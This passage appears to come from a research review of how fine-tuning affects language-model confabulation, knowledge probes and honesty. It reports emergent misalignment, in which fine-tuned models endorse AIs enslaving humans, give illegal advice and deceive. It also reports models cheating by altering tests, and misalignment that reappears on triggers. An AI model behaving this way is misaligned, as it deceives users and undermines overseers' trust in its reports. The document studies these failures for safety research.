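Kazei could change this decision without changing the model's knowledge. He pushed Qwen's hidden state away from refusal on 30 questions that it had refused, and it answered 77% of them wrongly. Under the same push, 93% of its correct answers to other questions stayed correct. A model with a silenced check would behave this way, because it would stop refusing but keep its knowledge. When he pushed in the opposite direction, every answer that had been wrong began like a refusal, but only 30% ended as refusals, because the model often went on to give an answer anyway. Forcing the model to begin with the usual opening words of a refusal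 had about the same effect, without any change to the hidden state.

A probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct tests monitoring more directly. For Qwen, this probe was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the control, the best classifier that didn't use hidden states. On obscure questions alone, the probe did worse than the control. On PopQA, a large set of questions about people, places and works, Llama's probe beat the control by about 25 points, compared with four for Qwen's. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei excluded the questions Llama had refused. He also tested probes across three sets of questions without retraining them. Llama's kept 81% of their margin over always guessing the more common outcome, while Qwen's and Gemma's lost all of it. Some small models therefore have a broad signal of their own accuracy before they answer, while a simple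 probe finds little of it in others.

### Do the false-premise questions pass this test?

Shi and colleagues don't report how well a classifier could do from the questions alone. Their false-premise questions come from *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which took some care to remove easy clues. Twenty people wrote 2,365 questions with false premises, then changed each question as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became the same request about Bill Gates. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) combined the original and corrected questions into the balanced test that Shi and colleagues used.

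Because of this pairing, length and sentence structure should reveal little. Hu and colleagues trained language models to sort the questions, and accuracy rose from 65% with 350 million parameters to 87% with 11 billion, compared with 50% for guessing. These models saw only the questions, but the larger ones also contain a lot of knowledge about the world, so their success doesn't come from wording alone. A classifier that only counts words might do much worse, which would make the test a fairly good one by Kazei's standard.

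The bigger problem, which also affected the unsolvable mathematics problems, is that no person or model could answer these questions. A probe can pick them out by detecting the mismatch between the sun and eyes. Seo and colleagues make the same objection to another test in the honesty study, which treats questions like "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable. Recognizing such a question takes reading comprehension and some general knowledge, but no information about what this particular model has stored.

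Shi and colleagues have therefore shown that a fine-tuned model can still represent what is wrong with a question while answering it as if nothing were wrong. They haven't shown that it still represents which ordinary facts it doesn't know. The fact that the same probe works before and after fine-tuning doesn't show this either. In its review of earlier work, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model can already do, and that tools built on a base model often work on its chat version. So a probe for the meaning of a question should still work, whatever fine-tuning has done to the model's check on its own knowledge.

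Models could also fail to use their knowledge of a premise without any damage from fine-tuning. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, it answered that they are, but when asked whether tigers lay eggs, it correctly answered that they don't. A question-answering model called MACAW originally challenged about 9% of false premises, but after training on 256 pairs of questions it challenged 81%. MACAW had never been good at this, so rapid improvement doesn't prove that a model is recovering an ability that earlier training suppressed. The training also led MACAW to call 24% of ordinary questions tricky, but mixing ordinary questions into the training reduced this to about 2%.

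The evidence so far favours the view that fine-tuning makes a model ignore the signal rather than destroying it, but only for defects that the model can recognize in the question itself. For gaps in a model's own knowledge, the closest evidence is still Becker and colleagues' experiment, in which rewritten training examples changed how often a model refused but hardly changed its d′. This result also fits a problem of control, though it can't rule out some loss of monitoring.

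### Answering or declining by default

The effect of a failed check depends on the model's default behavior. Claude 3.5 Haiku, as described earlier, declines by default, and signs of a familiar name switch that default off. Researchers have reported a similar arrangement in Gemma 2. Kazei found the reverse in Qwen 3 1.7B, which attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended. It answered all 153 obscure questions and got 102 wrong. Kazei searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for one that marked the model's invented answers, but found only features for topics and phrasing. These invented answers seem to be ordinary attempts to answer without the necessary fact.

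Kazei suggests that the training after pretraining determines whether a model refuses by default. Llama 3.2 3B refused 63% of the PopQA questions and Qwen 3 1.7B refused 1.7%, although they got about the same share right. A larger Qwen model also refused fewer than 2%, so size is unlikely to explain the gap. Llama 3's developers describe a training stage that teaches the model to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen 3 and Gemma describe no similar stage. But the models also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison can't prove that this stage caused the gap.

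If the defaults differ in this way, destroying a signal could have opposite effects in different models. A model like Claude 3.5 Haiku should decline too often if it lost its features for familiar names. To make it invent answers, fine-tuning would have to activate those features for unfamiliar names or weaken its default of declining. Qwen 3 1.7B has almost no check on obscure facts, so erasing a fact would probably be enough to make it invent an answer, as it already does with facts it doesn't know.

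## Fourth view: fine-tuning changes the character the model presents

On the fourth view, training on bad answers changes the kind of speaker the model presents itself as, not just its facts, its readiness to answer or its check on what it knows. After training on a few thousand careless or false answers, the model would behave like someone who is careless with the truth or dishonest on any subject.

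### Emergent misalignment

This view grew out of an experiment with computer code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. On selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful or dishonest behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

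In a control experiment, the model trained on the same flawed code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. This model didn't become misaligned in the same way, so the code itself can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the intent the answers imply, since it is helpful to give flawed code to someone who wants it but not to slip it into ordinary work.

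Misalignment also appeared in a base model, so it doesn't depend on the training that makes a model safe and helpful.

### What kind of speaker gives such answers

Pretraining text includes the words of honest experts, comedians, swindlers and fictional villains. A model predicts this text better if it can infer what kind of person is speaking, so it learns to imitate many characters. Later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default.

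Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a bad character the model can already play. Strengthening this character makes the bad training answers more probable, which is all the training rewards, but it also brings out the character's other habits on subjects the training didn't cover. In their experiments at OpenAI, models became misaligned after training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. When the researchers rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, some mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning.

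If this explanation is right, good behaviour should spread as well. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that it does. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and trained it further on examples of good behaviour on questions about harassment or illegal activity. The model then did better on other kinds of safety question, including kinds they had removed from the training data.

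### Reading a trait as a direction

To find a trait such as dishonesty inside a model, researchers can prompt the model to show the trait, prompt it again to suppress the trait, and compare the hidden states:

v = average hidden state with the trait − average hidden state without it

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers instead of thousands. If the average is (5, 2) when the model plays a dishonest speaker and (1, 2) when it plays an honest one, the difference is (4, 0). Scaling this difference to length one gives the trait direction, (1, 0). A new hidden state of (3, 4) lies 3 units along this direction, so the trait's strength is 3. Researchers can track this strength during fine-tuning or use the direction to steer the model.

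*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) surveys this work and lists directions for evil, flattery, humour, hallucination and other traits. The hallucination direction is the closest thing in this research to a disposition to confabulate that can be located inside a model. But the directions aren't independent, and fine-tuning tends to shift several of them together. A rise along the hallucination direction may therefore accompany some other change without causing anything.

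Wang and colleagues searched for the relevant traits instead of choosing them in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, the method that found the known-name features in Gemma, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", is active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture in four open models, where fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened features connected with safety and with the assistant's identity.

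### Removing the character during training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether misalignment can develop without such directions. The experiment used one model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the same speaker as careful. Because only the description changed, any difference in the hidden states had to come from it.

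Nadaf did this for many answers in four fields (medicine, finance, sport and code) and kept the four main directions of difference for each field. Each set of four spans a small subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional hidden states. The fields' subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would, so the model seems to represent recklessness in much the same way in all four fields.

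The next step was to fine-tune the model on bad advice while deleting this shared part from its hidden states:

h_new = h − U Uᵀ h

The columns of U are the directions to remove. In the two-number example, removing the direction (1, 0) turns (3, 4) into (0, 4).

After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, but none were when the persona subspace was removed throughout training. Removing a random subspace of the same size barely changed the rate (27.5%). Adding the persona directions to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice, caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

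However, the drop to zero may have occurred because the model didn't learn the bad advice, which left it nothing to generalize. Its score for giving such advice in the field it trained on also fell, from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf suggests that reckless advice in one field may be part of the same disposition as recklessness everywhere. The experiment can't confirm this, partly because both scores come from the same ratings. When Nadaf let the model train normally and removed the subspace only when it answered, misalignment fell by only 36%.

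There are two further reasons for caution. On the original code data, Nadaf's models gave misaligned answers about as often when the flawed code was presented as teaching material as when it was unexplained, so the effect of implied intent didn't appear in this smaller model's answers. The directions also distinguish reckless speakers from careful ones, rather than liars from truthful speakers. Recklessness probably includes carelessness about facts, but nobody checked whether the model invented more facts when the directions were added.

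### Training on answers of increasing wrongness

Bad medical advice is both false and harmful, so experiments with it can't show whether falsehood alone changes a model's character. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) removed the harm by using questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A model wrote a wrong answer to each question, then rewrote it three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated every version from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. When the question is where to go to see the Eiffel Tower, an answer at the lowest level is Madrid, one at the middle level is London, and one at the highest level is that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

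They fine-tuned Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters, on each level of error in each subject, and on correct answers as a control. Then they asked it unrelated questions like those in Betley and colleagues' study. In mathematics, 4% of the answers were misaligned after training on the mildest errors and more than 60% after training on the worst. The other three subjects showed the same trend. Misalignment was higher at levels where the original model had more strongly disbelieved the training answers, with a correlation above 0.8 in every subject. The model's general abilities hardly changed.

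The researchers tested the fine-tuned models' beliefs with new questions in two forms. On open questions, the models' answers were about as wrong as those they had trained on. On multiple-choice questions, which offered the right answer and one wrong answer from each level, the models still gave the right answer the highest probability. They had therefore not lost the facts, so the first view can't explain these errors. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from the conflict between the model's outputs and its beliefs.

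The multiple-choice result suggests that the model kept its belief, but a probe for truthfulness suggests that the model was losing that belief. The more wrong the training answers were, the less the probe could distinguish answers of that kind from the truth after fine-tuning. The multiple-choice result may also simply reflect the change of format. The model was trained to give wrong answers in sentences, and this behaviour may not have carried over to choosing letters from a list.

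Something besides disbelief also increases from level to level. Nobody sincerely says that the Eiffel Tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico, so the worst answers suggest a joker or a troll as much as a liar. Wang and colleagues had found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Part of this reversal comes from their scoring, which excluded absurd answers as incoherent. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of those answers. Still, the two results together make it doubtful that disbelief alone determines the damage.

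The fine-tuned models also shifted along trait directions when they answered 50 neutral questions. Of the eight traits the researchers tracked, dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) rose most, and they rose further with more wrong training answers. A confabulator is overconfident but not dishonest, so only one of these three traits fits confabulation.

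### One false fact in two settings

Developers change single facts in a model when the world changes, but they don't train models on thousands of absurd answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 12 facts in which the model had high confidence, such as that the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union.

For each fact they created two sets of false training answers. For the first set, they instructed a model to answer questions about the subject incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false. For the second, they described a world in which Remain had won, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. The researchers then deleted the instructions, leaving only questions and answers in the training data. Some questions were about the referendum, while others only touched on it, such as a request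 to plan a weekend in Paris for someone living in London.

Both sets taught the model to state the false fact. But for 11 of the 12 facts, the model became less misaligned after training on the coherent story than after training on the bare assertion. The researchers used their probe to measure how much of the old belief remained:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated statements

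Surviving belief is positive when the probe still scores the truth above the falsehood. After training on bare assertions, misalignment rose almost linearly with surviving belief, with a correlation of 0.96 excluding Pluto, the one fact that didn't fit. After training on coherent stories, surviving belief was mostly below zero, meaning the falsehood had replaced the truth, so these models were misinformed but not contradicting themselves.

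Belief can't be the whole explanation, because models that kept the same belief were less misaligned if they had trained on the coherent story. Since the researchers deleted the instructions, the remaining difference must come from the answers themselves. A simple word-counting classifier could tell the two sets of answers apart with 89% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 60%, not far above chance, on a fact it hadn't seen before. Filters for harmful content flagged almost none of the answers in either set. On the fourth view, a model told to deceive may write answers that sound slightly like a deceiver's, and another model can detect this even if a filter can't. Nobody has yet identified which features of the answers it would be detecting.

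Villegas-Suarez and colleagues warn that true updates could cause this harm too. An update that contradicts what a model learned earlier looks false to the model. If the model learns to repeat the update without believing it, the effect could be the same as training it on a falsehood. Their experiments didn't include true updates, so this is still a prediction.

### Small shares of bad data

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that collected questions with false premises, measured dishonesty more directly. In MASK, one of the tests it used, a model first answers a plain question to establish what it believes. The model then answers under pressure, for example as a salesperson for a product with a known health risk, and the test checks whether it contradicts its earlier answer.

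On one part of this test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 for honesty after training on correct medical answers and 38.0 after training on mistaken ones. For mathematics, the scores were 56.9 and 34.3. On another part, about spreading disinformation, training on mistaken mathematics answers had the opposite effect.

The researchers then mixed mistaken medical answers into Alpaca, the collection of ordinary instructions that Kaplan and colleagues also used. When the bad answers made up 1% of the mixture, the honesty score of Qwen 2.5 7B fell by 25% compared with the original model. Llama's fell by 8%. A second test, DeceptionBench, asks models to reason before they answer and counts the cases in which the answer contradicts the reasoning:

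| Share of bad medical answers | Deception rate, Qwen 2.5 7B | Deception rate, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 25.7% |
| 2% | 22.8% | – |
| 5% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 23.5% |
| 30% | – | 30.6% |
| 50% | – | 26.7% |

Qwen's rate rises steadily, but Llama's fluctuates with no clear trend. Judging from the percentages, the test has about 180 questions, so Qwen's first increase, from 18.9% to 22.8%, is seven more deceptive answers. The steady rise is better evidence than any single increase. Hu and colleagues have shown that a small share of bad data can make some models more broadly dishonest, but the evidence for the 1% threshold comes mainly from one of those models.

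Wang and colleagues needed far more bad data to produce misaligned answers, about 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for insecure code. But the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad. A model's character may therefore begin to shift before ordinary tests detect the change.

### More than one bad character

Bad training sets do not all seem to strengthen the same character, which complicates the fourth view. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad security or legal advice, always chose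 the aligned description, although they also gave many harmful answers.

Wrong trivia seems to belong with the first group. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-4.1 rated themselves as more harmful after training on wrong trivia. Such ratings are hard to interpret. A model that describes itself as harmful may be continuing to play a villain, and one that describes itself as harmless may be deceiving the researcher or may lack any information about its own behaviour.

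The characters also differ in how accurate they are. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona feature, GPT-4o recommended more illegal acts but didn't make more factual errors. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase errors. So a model's rate of misaligned answers doesn't predict how often it will make things up.

The bad character may be hard to remove, even though it is easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour in a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that several common remedies, including further training on good examples, can leave misalignment that reappears when a prompt contains certain triggers. A model that seems honest again on general questions may therefore still be dishonest on prompts that resemble its bad training data.

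### A liar or a confabulator?

In ordinary usage, liars know that what they say is false. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) applies this to models and counts a false answer as a lie only if the model knows the correct one. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) separates the two cases by what the model is trying to do:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | intent to lie)

*Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a "knowing falsehood" as an answer containing at least one statement the model believes is false. This definition avoids the question of intent, but the paper concedes that it is hard to say in general what a model believes.

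By that definition, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' models knowingly say false things, at least if their multiple-choice answers show what they believe. A model that says the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid but picks Paris from a list is more like a liar than a confabulator. Schnider's retired psychiatrist, by contrast, acted on her false belief. The models trained on a coherent false story resemble witnesses who come to believe an interviewer's false details.

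These comparisons depend on reading a model's beliefs correctly, which probes may fail to do for two reasons. First, they may detect the effects of fine-tuning instead of beliefs. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained honest and dishonest versions of five models, and probes told their hidden states apart almost perfectly. But probes can detect fine-tuning whatever the training data contained, and these probes performed near chance on reworded questions. Zolfaghari uses the term "synthetic dishonesty" for models trained on wrong answers, to avoid assuming that they still represent the right ones. Second, a probe might detect what the character a model is playing holds to be true, and miss what the underlying model has stored. Beckmann and Butlin cite research in which the direction that separates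 true claims from false ones depended on the character.

Even with these doubts, there is a good argument that training on unknown facts and training on known falsehoods teach different things. Nadaf describes one explanation of emergent misalignment as the "inference" account, in which the model treats its training answers as evidence about who wrote them. In the language of probability, each answer would change the odds like this:

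odds of a dishonest speaker after the answer = odds before × P(answer | dishonest speaker) / P(answer | honest speaker)

Suppose a dishonest speaker would place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid 5% of the time and an honest one 0.01% of the time. Seeing that answer multiplies the odds that the speaker is dishonest by 500. But if the question is where someone the model has never heard of was born, the model can't tell whether "Shanghai" is true. Either speaker is then equally likely to give that answer and the odds stay the same, so training on unknown facts shouldn't make a model dishonest.

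Fine-tuning might instead teach the model that the speaker is an honest expert. If an honest speaker with only the model's knowledge would decline 40% of questions about birthplaces, while a bluffer would answer them all, each answer multiplies the odds that the speaker is the bluffer rather than the honest speaker by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Twenty answers in a row multiply them by more than 27,000. But the answers fit an expert just as well as a bluffer, since an expert who knows everyone's birthplace never needs to decline. A model that imitates an expert without having the expert's knowledge will invent fluent, specific answers, with nothing in its training to mark them as lies. This is much closer to confabulation than bluffing is, and it makes the fourth view hard to distinguish from the second, which holds that the model has learned a habit of answering.

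Training doesn't literally calculate these odds, and no experiment here tests the prediction. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 facts but dropped the ones the model had never believed, all about events after its training data ended. They leave the effect of training on such facts to future work.

### How much of this is fabrication?

Most of these studies count answers that are harmful or that contradict the model's beliefs, so they would miss a model inventing a stranger's birthday. MASK can't detect this kind of invention because the model has no belief about the birthday for its answer to contradict. Betley and colleagues found a marked difference on TruthfulQA, but that test measures whether a model repeats common human misconceptions, not whether it makes up new falsehoods.

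Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring fabrication itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated, for example by altering the tests meant to check the code. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it more often gave answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often made up facts about events after its training data ended. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning also gave more answers to questions that required missing tools, but it didn't invent more facts about recent events. Strengthening GPT-4o's features for deception, descriptions of crimes or the toxic persona also led it to invent more facts.

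The GPT-4o result reaches the third of the four steps set out at the beginning, because training on code changed how the model answered factual questions. It is the best evidence that a shift in character can increase fabrication. But neither test included questions that the model could properly answer, so a lower threshold for answering would explain the increase equally well.

It is also unclear how often ordinary training data would cause such a shift. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect mathematics solutions written by people, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned unless the model had also become incoherent. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents about bad behaviour didn't reliably cause misalignment, but questions and answers that a model had generated from the same documents did. The strongest results therefore come from deliberately wrong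 data generated by language models, whereas a set of true biographies of people the model hasn't learned about contains no deliberate errors.

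## Tests that would decide between the views

Suppose a chat model has learned the answers to 600 of 1,000 factual questions. It answers those 600 correctly, invents answers to 100 of the others and declines the remaining 300. After fine-tuning, it answers 500 of the same 1,000 questions correctly and 200 incorrectly, and again declines 300. It now gives twice as many wrong answers, but these totals don't show why, because at least three different changes would produce them.

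Of the 500 answers the model knew, fine-tuning may have replaced 100 with confident wrong ones. The model would then treat the other 400 questions as before.

The model may instead still be able to produce all 600 correct answers but have become worse at telling them apart from made-up ones. In that case, it still declines 300 questions, but it could have answered 100 of them correctly, and it gives 100 more made-up answers.

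The model may instead have all 600 correct answers stored but give 100 wrong ones because it now imitates a speaker who is careless or dishonest about facts.

A lower threshold for answering can't produce these totals by itself. It would leave the 600 correct answers unchanged and turn 100 abstentions into wrong answers, for totals of 600 correct, 200 wrong and 200 declined. It could still be part of the explanation. If fine-tuning erased 100 facts and left nothing in their place, a cautious model would answer 500 questions correctly and 100 wrongly, and decline 400. A lower threshold could then turn 100 of those abstentions into wrong answers, for totals of 500 correct, 200 wrong and 300 declined.

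### Forced answers and multiple choice

To separate these cases, researchers can ask the questions again without letting the model decline, and then a third time as multiple choice. As before, a known question is one that the model gets right when it has to answer. The hit rate is the share of known questions that it answers when it may decline, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for unknown questions. The table leaves out lucky guesses.

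| What changed | Correct when it must answer | Correct in multiple choice | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before fine-tuning) | 600 | 600 | 100% | 25% |
| 100 facts overwritten | 500 | 500 | 100% | 40% |
| Worse check | 600 | 600 | 83% | 50% |
| 100 facts misstated | 500 | 600 | 100% | 40% |
| Lower threshold only | 600 | 600 | 100% | 50% |

Forcing the model to answer exposes the worse check, because the model then gives the 100 answers it had withheld. It gives the same wrong answers whether facts were overwritten or only misstated. A multiple-choice test can distinguish these two cases if the options include both the right answer and the model's own wrong one.

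When fine-tuning overwrites 100 facts, the false-alarm rate rises from 25% to 40%, but only because 100 questions have moved from the known group to the unknown group. The model handles the 400 questions it never knew the answers to exactly as it did before. Researchers should therefore also calculate the rate for those 400 questions alone. It stays at 25% if facts were overwritten or misstated, and rises to 50% if the check became worse or the threshold dropped.

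Multiple-choice tests can also mislead, because a model may recognize a fact that it can no longer recall. A correct choice shows that the model still has the fact, but not that it could recall the fact when it wrote a wrong answer. A habit of writing false sentences may also not carry over to choosing lettered answers, as could have happened in the experiments on wrong trivia and mathematics.

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, applied a version of Koriat and Goldsmith's method to 20 language models. Each model had to answer every question and then say whether it wanted to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether it would bet on it. The main score is

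withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong answer) − P(withdraw | right answer)

This score equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the worked count it would be 75 points before fine-tuning, 60 with overwritten or misstated facts, 50 with a lower threshold and 33 with a worse check. A drop therefore doesn't show that the check got worse, because a lower threshold also reduces the score.

Several of Cacioli's results are ambiguous for this reason. Five models kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong, so their scores were near zero. They may have been unable to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, or they may have had some ability to do so but a very low threshold for keeping an answer. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. Scores also varied greatly between tasks, so a comparison before and after fine-tuning has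 to use the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 8 points on learning the rules of an invented vocabulary and 93 on comparing quantities.

### Asking again in other words

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the fact, or only because one wording of the question failed to bring it out. Kim and colleagues propose a re-elicitation test to separate these cases. The test repeats the question in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, using several different instructions and randomness settings.

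If any of these attempts produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question psychologists ask: how many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark? Many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. If no attempt succeeds but the model admits doubt at least once, they call the error expressed uncertainty and don't count it as hallucination. If every attempt produces a wrong answer with no sign of doubt, they call the error a confabulation.

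About ten paraphrases are enough for stable labels. Further paraphrases can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit on the share of errors where the model can't retrieve the fact.

Kim and colleagues labelled the errors of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on two sets of factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. An error counts as expressed uncertainty if the model admits doubt in even one of many attempts, so the models may still have answered most of the time. But when given the option, they could admit ignorance about most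 of the facts they couldn't produce.

The labels also predict which errors existing methods can fix. Methods that estimate a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they caught, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. Before the "I don't know" instruction, the uncertainty methods missed about a third of both kinds of error. Afterwards, they missed half of the few remaining confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions. They also gave their highest hallucination scores to answers in which the model had already expressed uncertainty. These averages are rough because results varied widely between methods, but methods that read hidden states consistently caught confabulations better than those that relied on the model's written statements about its certainty.

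Kim and colleagues' use of "confabulation" nearly reverses the clinical emphasis. They reserve the word for errors that occur because a model lacks knowledge or can't retrieve it, whereas clinicians focus on why patients fail to reject false answers. If a fine-tuned model misstated a fact in reply to every paraphrase of a question, the test would label this confabulation even if the model still stored the fact, so the test can't replace multiple choice.

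Because one success is enough, a model can also pass by lucky guessing. With a 2% chance of guessing right on each independent attempt, it has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 45% chance in 30. Many of the semantic illusions were close to this case. For half of them, Gemma answered no more than about 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama no more than 13%. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, it would be safer to count how many paraphrases the model answers correctly before and after than to check whether it answers any correctly.

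### Questions about things that don't exist

All these methods depend on knowing which facts a model had before fine-tuning. Questions about things that don't exist avoid this problem, because fine-tuning has no fact to erase and any substantive answer is made up.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, created 62,411 made-up names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Other examples are "Battle for Wagner" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only names that never appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked 23 models about the names and used another model to judge whether each reply declined to answer.

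The six models that took the full test treated an invented term as real 16% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33% of the time when asked what it meant. For Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, tested on a smaller set of terms, the figures were 6% and 42%. A model can therefore often reject an invented term when asked directly, and still explain it when the question presupposes that it exists.

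This contrast could help test the third view without examining the model's internals. If fine-tuning makes a model explain more non-existent things while leaving its answers about existence as accurate as before, its check still works but no longer affects its explanations. If its answers about existence also become less accurate, the check may be broken, although a strong habit of answering "yes" would have the same effect.

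Non-existent things also seem to be a reasonable stand-in for obscure real ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer, across eight models, two kinds of name and four kinds of question. The rates for non-existent things correlated at 0.78 with the rates for rare real things, but at only 0.31 with the rates for common ones. However, the models that declined most often also tended to decline more questions about common real things, so counting only replies about non-existent things wouldn't be enough to distinguish good judgement from general caution.

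Some of their results compare specialized models with general ones. Google's MedGemma invented answers about non-existent medical terms 47% of the time, compared with 90% for a general Gemma model of the same size. BioMistral invented them more often than the general Mistral model, 76% of the time compared with 67%. SaulLM, a legal model, invented answers about non-existent legal terms 90% of the time, compared with 64% for Mistral. Specialized training can evidently make a model invent answers more often or less often. The comparisons can't show what caused the differences, because the developers didn't match the models' training data or methods.

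A reply that declines to answer can still contain made-up information. Jung and Gonen checked by hand 64 replies that declined to answer, and 17% included false information about something else. One model wrote that it knew of no "Delta Air train crash" and then described a different, made-up incident.

### Four training sets for one model

A decisive experiment would start with a single chat model that declines many questions it can't answer. Llama 3.1 8B would be a good choice because it invented answers in only 7% of Jung and Gonen's tests. Gemma 3 12B did so in 73%, which leaves less room for fine-tuning to raise the rate.

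Researchers would fine-tune several copies of the model on each of four training sets:

- Unknown truths, such as the correct birthplaces of people the model knows nothing about.
- Known falsehoods, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid.
- Invented sources, in which the answer is true and familiar but the book or article it cites doesn't exist.
- Familiar truths, which the model could already state.

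The four sets should match in size, subject, answer length and tone. Every answer should cite a source, but only the third set should cite invented ones. The other three sets should cite sources the model already knows.

Half of the invented sources should have famous authors, and half should have authors who don't appear in the model's training data. The model can't distinguish an invented book by an unknown author from a real book missing from its training data, so these examples should affect it the same way as true facts it wasn't trained on. A made-up Jane Austen novel is different because the model can probably list her real ones. If only the invented books by famous authors made the model more dishonest, the cause would be that the model recognized the falsehoods, not merely that it was trained on them.

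Testing models throughout training, rather than only at the end, would also help by showing when each change occurs. In the experiments on unknown facts, models forgot old facts only as they learned the new ones. A habit of answering could appear much sooner, because a model can learn to supply a plausible birthplace before it has memorized any. If a model stopped declining to answer during the first pass through the training data, while it still remembered all the old facts, it would have acquired the habit before any damage to its memory.

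One more copy could learn the unknown truths with the self-distillation method of Kaplan and colleagues, which trains the model to stay close to a saved version of itself. This should protect old facts, but it should also preserve any habit of answering learned in the first pass, because the saved version would already have that habit. If the self-distilled model kept its old facts and still declined to answer much less often than the original model, lost knowledge couldn't be the reason.

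### Paying the model to decline

The tests would measure how far confabulation spreads across all four steps, from facts close to the training examples to prompts that reward the model for declining to answer. Essay tasks would need to ask for references that researchers can look up, and programming tasks would need to be ones where the model could easily call functions that don't exist.

In the last step, the prompt would state a scoring rule. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and declining earns a credit between zero and one. The model should answer only when its chance of being right is greater than the credit.

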